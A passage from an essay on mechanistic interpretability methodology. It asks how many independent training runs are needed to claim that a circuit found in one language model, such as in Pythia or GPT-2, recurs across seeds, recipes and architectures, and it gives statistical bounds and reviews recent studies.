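| Model | Overlap between repeats at the same word frequency | Overlap between different frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 |
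| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The 0.366 in the last row is weak evidence that the largest model uses different circuits for rare and common words, because the method reaches only 0.385 even when the frequency stays the same. The confidence intervals for all five gaps exclude zero, so frequency affects which edges ACDC selects, but by very little.

The overlap between repeated analyses of the same network also varies. In the bootstrap results from Méloux and colleagues for the name task, overlaps in GPT-2 small had a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so an overlap of 0.1 between two runs would be more than four standard deviations below the mean. In Llama-3.2-1B, the mean was 0.39 and the standard deviation 0.33, so some repeated analyses of that one network probably overlap by 0.1 or less.

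The repeats should vary everything that varies in the comparison between runs, and nothing else. If we use the same prompts for both runs but new prompts for each repeat, the baseline will be too low, because the runs share some sampling noise and the repeats don't. A real difference between the networks could then go unnoticed. If we instead use the same prompts for every repeat but different ones for the two runs, the training seed will look more important than it is.

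Even a well-designed baseline leaves out errors in matching components between runs, which don't arise within one network because head 5 is always the same head. Suppose two runs have identical circuits made of edges between heads, but we match only 90% of the heads correctly. Both ends of an edge are then matched correctly about 81% of the time, and the overlap falls from 1 to about $0.81/(2-0.81)\approx0.68$, even if the method that finds the circuits makes no mistakes. As a partial check, we can match each head in run A to its best counterpart in run B, then match that head back to A. If we don't return to the original head, the match is ambiguous, and we should report the overlap with and without the edges that depend on it.

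## What can a circuit found in one trained model show about its architecture?

If repeated analyses of one network find the same circuit, we can be fairly confident that the network contains it. But even a hundred such analyses cover only one training run, and researchers who write that "GPT-2 small" completes names in a certain way usually intend the claim to cover more than one set of weights. How far they can generalize depends on how many runs they checked, how those runs differed, and how loosely they described the circuit.

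### What a number of runs can establish

We can treat a trained model as a random draw from all the runs its recipe could produce. Suppose a share $p$ of those runs contain the circuit. The chance that $n$ independent runs all contain it is then $p^n$. If $p^n$ is below 0.05, finding the circuit every time would be a surprising coincidence, so we can rule out that value of $p$ with 95% confidence. The smallest share we can't rule out is

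$$p_{\min}=0.05^{1/n}.$$

A few public collections are large enough for such a test. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal and colleagues did nine new training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and published 154 checkpoints of each run. The older MultiBERTs collection contains 25 runs of BERT.

| Runs checked, all with the circuit | Lower bound on its share of all runs | Public networks that allow the test |
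|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Most released models |
| 5 | 55% | GPT-2 small |
| 9 | 72% | The new Pythia runs at any one size |
| 25 | 89% | MultiBERTs |
| 50 | 94% | The smaller networks of Bali and colleagues |

To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of runs contain a circuit, we would need to find it in 29 runs without a miss. To show that at least 95% of runs contain it, we would need 59. With nine runs, a single miss lowers the bound on the share of runs that contain the circuit from 72% to 57%.

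The 5% for a single run reflects how little one run can rule out, and it doesn't mean that the circuit is rare. If the share of runs containing the circuit seemed equally likely beforehand to be anything from 0% to 100%, finding the circuit once would give a two-in-three chance of finding it in the next run. Someone with good reasons to expect the circuit can be more confident, but mostly because of those reasons rather than the single run.

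Even 5% is too high if the researchers based their description of the circuit on that same run, because the run was certain to fit it. Every network might contain a different circuit for the task. Only the runs that researchers check afterwards count towards $n$.

Choosing which circuit to report after looking at all the runs causes a similar problem. Suppose each of 20 candidate circuits occurs in half of all runs, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them turns up in all five runs of a study is $1-(1-1/32)^{20}\approx47\%$. The researchers would then report that circuit and wrongly conclude from the table that it occurs in at least 55% of runs.

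The runs also have to be independent. The fine-tuned copies of BERT discussed earlier all started from one pretrained network, so fifty such copies would count as one run for a claim about pretraining. The test also must not report the circuit in runs that lack it. If it does so in 30% of them, the bound for nine runs drops from 72% to 60%.

### Dropping the runs that failed

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained the GPT-2 small architecture from eight seeds. Five runs reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Oskin excluded those three from the main analysis.

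Suppose all five remaining runs contained some circuit and none of the failed ones did. The bound would be 55% for runs that train successfully, but only 29% for all runs. Researchers can reasonably leave out the failed runs, since nobody would deploy those networks, as long as they report the exclusion and define failure without looking at the circuit. If they discard a run because its heads look odd, the remaining runs will agree because of how they were chosen.

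Oskin avoided this by separating the seeds on quality alone, before measuring how readable the networks were, and by publishing results for all eight. The failed runs scored 41 to 49 on how well a neuron's weights reveal the inputs that drive it, and the successful runs scored 34 to 38, so a researcher who kept the most readable networks would have kept the failed ones.

A failed training run can be harder to spot. Among the 50 Pythia runs (45 new and 5 original), van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers, both with 410 million weights, whose loss suddenly spiked during training. Their weight statistics had diverged from those of the other runs long before their benchmark scores fell. If a study used an early checkpoint from one of these runs, the benchmark scores would not reveal the problem.

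### Do the runs even behave alike?

Two runs can't share a mechanism for a behaviour that only one of them has. Van der Wal and colleagues compared different seeds' answers on multiple-choice tests using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If each question has four options and the runs choose all four equally often, that means two runs give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Accuracy was still generally consistent across seeds.

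The disagreement also occurs in larger models. Smith, Reddy and Schwab, in *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, retrained a model with 1.7 billion weights, changing the starting weights, the order of the data or the subset of data. The variants had different output distributions, which became more similar as training went on. The abstract gives results for outputs, not circuits, but the design suits this question because it varies the data as well as the seed.

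For a study of circuits, the simplest precaution is to compare runs on prompts that they all answer correctly with similar confidence.

### Five things that might recur

Trott takes his five kinds of correspondence from neurophysiology, where researchers generalise about cell types even though no two brains have identical wiring. They compare cells by what they do, when they are active, which genes they express and what they connect to. Each kind of correspondence between circuits supports a different claim and lets us reuse a different part of the original finding.

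| Correspondence | Example of a claim | What we could reuse in a new run |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Some head attends to the previous token | The test that identifies the head |
| Development | The head appears after about 2 billion tokens | The point in training at which to look |
| Position | The head is about halfway through the layers | The layers to search |
| Relation | The head feeds an induction head | The wiring diagram |
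| Configuration | The head occupies a certain region of weight space | The weights or directions themselves |

A less detailed claim is likely to be true of more runs, but it tells us less about each one. For example, "some head attends to the previous token" might hold in every run, "a head in layer 3 or 4 does" in most of them, and "head 2 of layer 3 does" in hardly any, because head numbers are arbitrary. A study that establishes the lower bound for a loose description therefore can't apply it to a more precise one.

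Trott considers induction heads promising candidates for generalisation because they meet four of the five criteria. Heads with this function occur in models of many sizes, form at similar points in training, depend on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, and tend to be at similar relative depths. He suggests that this is partly because their function concerns the sequence of tokens itself and directly helps to predict the next one. Researchers didn't start from a human concept and look for a matching head.

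Correspondence of configuration is the most demanding kind, since we can rotate a network's coordinates without changing what it computes. If the account in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* is right, a version of this correspondence holds once the runs are aligned. The paper predicts that tools built on activations, such as steering vectors, will transfer between aligned runs better than tools built on weights or individual components. A steering vector could then work in a new run even though a list of important heads would not.

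### When heads appear, and where

Trott tested development and position with heads that attend to the previous token, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights). He ran ten English stories through each network at 16 checkpoints. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$, the head's score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1),$$

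the average share of attention that goes to the previous token. For each network he tracked the highest score of any head.

The score rose sharply at around 1,000 steps for every seed. A single smooth curve fitted to all 36 runs explained 95% of the variation. In larger networks, the score began rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The correlation between the curves of any two runs of the same size averaged 0.99.

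The heads' positions were much less regular. In the smallest networks, the heads usually formed in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Trott suggests that training may have several stable outcomes. Across network sizes, there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers.

If all nine runs of a size have such a head, the bound is 72% for that size. If all 36 runs do, the average share across the four sizes must be at least 92%. That is strong evidence for the loose claim that networks trained in this way develop a head with this attention pattern early on.

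The timing is less precise than a correlation of 0.99 suggests. The checkpoints include steps 512 and 1,000 but none in between, so a head that appeared at step 550 would look much like one that appeared at step 950. Curves that all jump between the same two checkpoints correlate strongly whatever else differs, and even networks of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.95. The curves also track whichever head scores highest, so they could look the same even if one head took over the role from another.

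All 36 runs used the same data, batch size and learning-rate schedule. The learning rate was still rising at step 1,000, which could help determine when induction heads form. Other groups have reported induction heads forming at a similar point, after 2 to 5 billion tokens, so the timing probably isn't peculiar to Pythia. But comparing seeds alone can't show that the timing comes from the architecture.

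Trott measured attention but didn't ablate the heads, and he notes that attention alone can't firmly establish what they do. *Start Making Sense(s)* shows how an attention pattern can mislead. In the main release of the smallest Pythia, one head put 76% of its attention from an ambiguous noun ("lamb") on the clarifying word just before it ("marinated"). When Rivière and Trott inserted a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mostly to "of". It was largely attending to the previous token, whatever that token was. If we had called it a disambiguation head and found its counterpart in nine other runs, we would have confirmed only that a head attending largely to the previous token recurs.

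Different claims in one study can also rest on different numbers of runs. Rivière and Trott repeated their analysis of the heads' development on all seeds of the smallest model, but their main ablations used only one run at each of two model sizes. The evidence about timing therefore covers many more runs than the evidence that the heads matter.

Runs can also correspond in their overall organisation. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied four seeds of a two-layer transformer with 16 heads. For each token in its context, they measured how small changes to each head's weights affect the prediction of that token relative to predictions in general. They then plotted the resulting 16 numbers per token on two-dimensional maps. In all four runs, the same kinds of token, such as numbers and word endings, tended to be in the same parts of the map, and the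 maps developed in similar ways. This is suggestive, but the comparison is mostly visual. In the run they examined most closely, a single direction explained 95% of the variation, so networks that differ in detail could easily produce maps with the same overall shape.

### Algorithms that outlast their heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. In the model with 160 million weights, head 6 of layer 4 began copying names after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the main successor head, which continues sequences such as "11, 12", lost that role to a head six layers later. Performance on the tasks hardly changed.

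They then asked whether the model still used the same algorithm for the name task. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Some heads detect which name has already occurred twice.
2. Other heads use this to steer attention away from the repeated name.
3. A last group copies the remaining name to the output or suppresses the repeated one.

For each step, the researchers ablated the heads with the expected role and divided the resulting damage by the damage from ablating every component that could affect that step. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed stable through the rest of training in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. Other mechanisms could still contribute much to a step with a ratio of 50%, but a sudden change of algorithm should have changed the ratios.

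Tigges and colleagues used only one run of each size, so this doesn't test different seeds. Each checkpoint keeps nearly all its weights from the one before, so an algorithm could persist even if other starting weights would have led to a different one. Comparing sizes is more informative because networks of different sizes can't have the same starting weights. Five sizes have the same algorithm, apart from a difference in which heads detect the repeated name. If we count those as five successes, the share of runs that would produce the algorithm, averaged across these sizes, is at least 55%.

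This is close to weak universality, in which the general method recurs but the components vary. A claim about particular heads in a single run may therefore hold only for the checkpoint studied. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may be solvable by more algorithms.

### From a recipe to an architecture

Fifty runs that differ only in their seeds share the same architecture, training data and optimiser, so we can't use them to work out which of the three a circuit comes from. We know the optimiser can matter because Bali and colleagues found more stable heads when they trained with AdamW.

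A study that can train fifty networks could instead train five seeds of each of ten recipes, for example by combining five collections of text with two optimisers. If the circuit appeared in all fifty runs, we could conclude less about each recipe (that the circuit appears in at least 55% of its runs, instead of 94%) but much more about the architecture. If it appeared only in networks trained on computer code, we would know that it depends on the data. A bound calculated from all fifty runs would still apply only to the average of these ten recipes. Trott asks what a representative sample of language models would be. There is no good answer yet, because nobody has defined the population of recipes to sample from.

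Researchers more often compare released models, which differ in many ways at once. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) tested four Qwen models, one Llama and one Gemma on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" Each model answered at least 98% correctly. The researchers then copied the output of one attention head at a time from a prompt whose answer is yes into the same prompt with the numbers swapped. A head scores 1 if copying its output changes the model's output all the way to what it was on the first prompt.

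| Model | Highest-scoring head | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3b | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7b | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma2-9b-instruct | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that one or two heads produce the signal in the Qwen models, while many components together produce it in Llama and Gemma. The scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, whose top head scores 2.6 times as high as the next one, a wider gap than in any of the Qwen models.

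Their other evidence is that prompts with different answers already form separate groups before the top head's layer in Llama and Gemma, but only after it in the Qwen models. They looked for these groups along the two directions in which the residual stream varies most. If the Qwen networks compute the answer earlier but store it in a direction with less variation, this method would miss it.

The circuits within the Qwen family also vary more than the researchers imply by calling them highly consistent. The strongest connection between two heads scored 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7b and 0.02 in Qwen3-4b.

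The families probably differ, since Gemma looks unlike the Qwen models on both tests. But we can't attribute the difference to architecture, because the families also differ in training data and tokenizer, the Llama and Gemma models had extra training to follow instructions, and the study includes only one run of each model. The agreement among the Qwen models could likewise come from shared data. The result is still a reason not to assume that a circuit found in a Qwen model also exists in Gemma.

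### Does it matter if a circuit is peculiar to one run?

Bali and colleagues argue that a circuit may be entirely spurious if nobody has found it in other runs. They give the example of a model trained on data about a disease. A researcher finds a feature that affects the model's diagnoses and takes it for a clue to the biology. If retrained models don't have that feature, the feature may have nothing to do with the disease.

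A feature's absence from other training runs is a good reason for caution about what it implies about the disease, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. If ablating the feature changes the diagnoses, the model uses it. A feature that appears in every run may still not be a sign of the disease. If the scans of sicker patients mostly came from one hospital, every run might learn to recognise that hospital's scanner. A true sign of the disease could also appear in only some runs because other signs predict the diagnosis equally well. Retraining shows whether a feature depends on the seed, but determining whether it reflects the disease requires evidence from outside the data.

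People who monitor or edit one deployed model can reasonably argue that they need to know only how that model works, even if other training runs produce different circuits. Trott concedes this for research that aims only to describe individual models, but he argues that interpretability researchers mostly want general laws and that their work would be far more tractable if findings carried over to other models.

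I think the reply is right about a fixed set of weights. It is weaker once a developer updates the model. Tigges and colleagues found that roles can move between heads even within one training run, so someone who relies on a monitor would have to check it again after every update. A safety argument that covers future versions of a model is also a general claim, even if its evidence comes from one version.

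Another objection is that automated tools can repeat the analysis on each new model, so nobody needs to predict what an unexamined model contains. Trott answers that a theory of which models share mechanisms would be a sign of progress in itself, and that researchers would need its vocabulary to make sense of thousands of separate analyses. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that someone with a reliable tool that takes little compute would have to generalise across models. In practice, reliability is a problem because current tools can return quite different circuits from the same network. Results from earlier runs therefore remain a useful check on whether a new circuit is plausible.

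Trott also considers whether function alone is enough to call two circuits the same. He grants that it is probably the only strictly necessary criterion, and treats the others as further evidence. But matching function is not enough for someone moving a monitor to a new run, who also has to attach it to the right component.

### What a study should report

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What to report |
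|---|---|---|
| This run uses the circuit | Ablations, and repeated analyses with new prompts and tool seeds | The model and checkpoint, the inputs, the ablation method and the agreement between repeats |
| Runs of this recipe use it | The same test, fixed in advance, on new runs | How many runs the researchers trained, excluded and found to contain the circuit, with the lower bound |
| The architecture leads to it | Several seeds of each of several recipes | Results for each recipe, and every setting that stayed the same |

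A claim about a circuit should specify the inputs used to find it, even when the claim covers only one training run. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits that EAP-IG found on one variant of a task often failed to explain the same model's behaviour on another variant. For some pairs of variants, neither circuit worked on the other variant.

Repeating a circuit search on one trained model also shows which parts of the circuit are worth looking for in models from other training runs. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their search three times on Pythia-70m, 82% of the edges common to all their word-frequency conditions appeared every time. Edges found in only one condition almost never did, so their absence from another model would not be evidence that the two models differ.

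A study that claims a component is important should report the effect of ablating it in every run, not just count the runs that contain it, because the component may be essential in one run and redundant in another. If $n+1$ runs are independent and use the same training recipe, each is equally likely to have the smallest effect, so the chance that a new run has a smaller effect than all $n$ earlier ones is $1/(n+1)$, or 10% after nine runs.

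### When there is only one run

Most large models have been trained only once. When van der Wal and colleagues described their collection, another group had trained ten 7-billion-parameter networks from different seeds but hadn't released the checkpoints. Trott says the scarcity of repeated runs makes generalisation hard to study but no less important, and suggests using open collections such as Pythia and OLMo 2.

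Some questions about large models can be studied in small ones. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how well linguistic information could be read from networks of different sizes during training, and the results had an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes. They also fitted a model of training phases to the smaller networks and used it to predict which runs with 410 million weights would underperform. This worked when the model was fitted to networks with 31, 70 and 160 million weights, but not to those with 14 million.

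Findings about individual heads seem to carry over less well from small models to large ones. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, several heads in the 410-million-weight Pythia kept attending to the clarifying word when the researchers reworded the sentences, while those in the smallest model mostly didn't. Ablating the chosen heads did about 30 times as much damage in the smallest model as in the larger one. Training a small model from several seeds is therefore a better guide to whether and when a large model learns something than to which heads it will depend on.

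A developer could also start new training runs of the large model and stop them early. Several known circuits in Pythia form within the first 2 to 10 billion of its 300 billion training tokens. Nine new runs that stopped at 10 billion tokens would together use about 30% of the compute of one full run. If they followed the original learning-rate schedule, the developer could see whether the circuit usually forms, though not whether the same heads keep their roles afterwards.

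Outside researchers without that budget can write down a precise description of the circuit and the test that identifies it before the developer releases the next version, then run the test on that version. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the new version will probably differ in its data and settings as well as its seed. Finding the circuit again would be stronger evidence than another analysis of the old weights, because the description could have been wrong.
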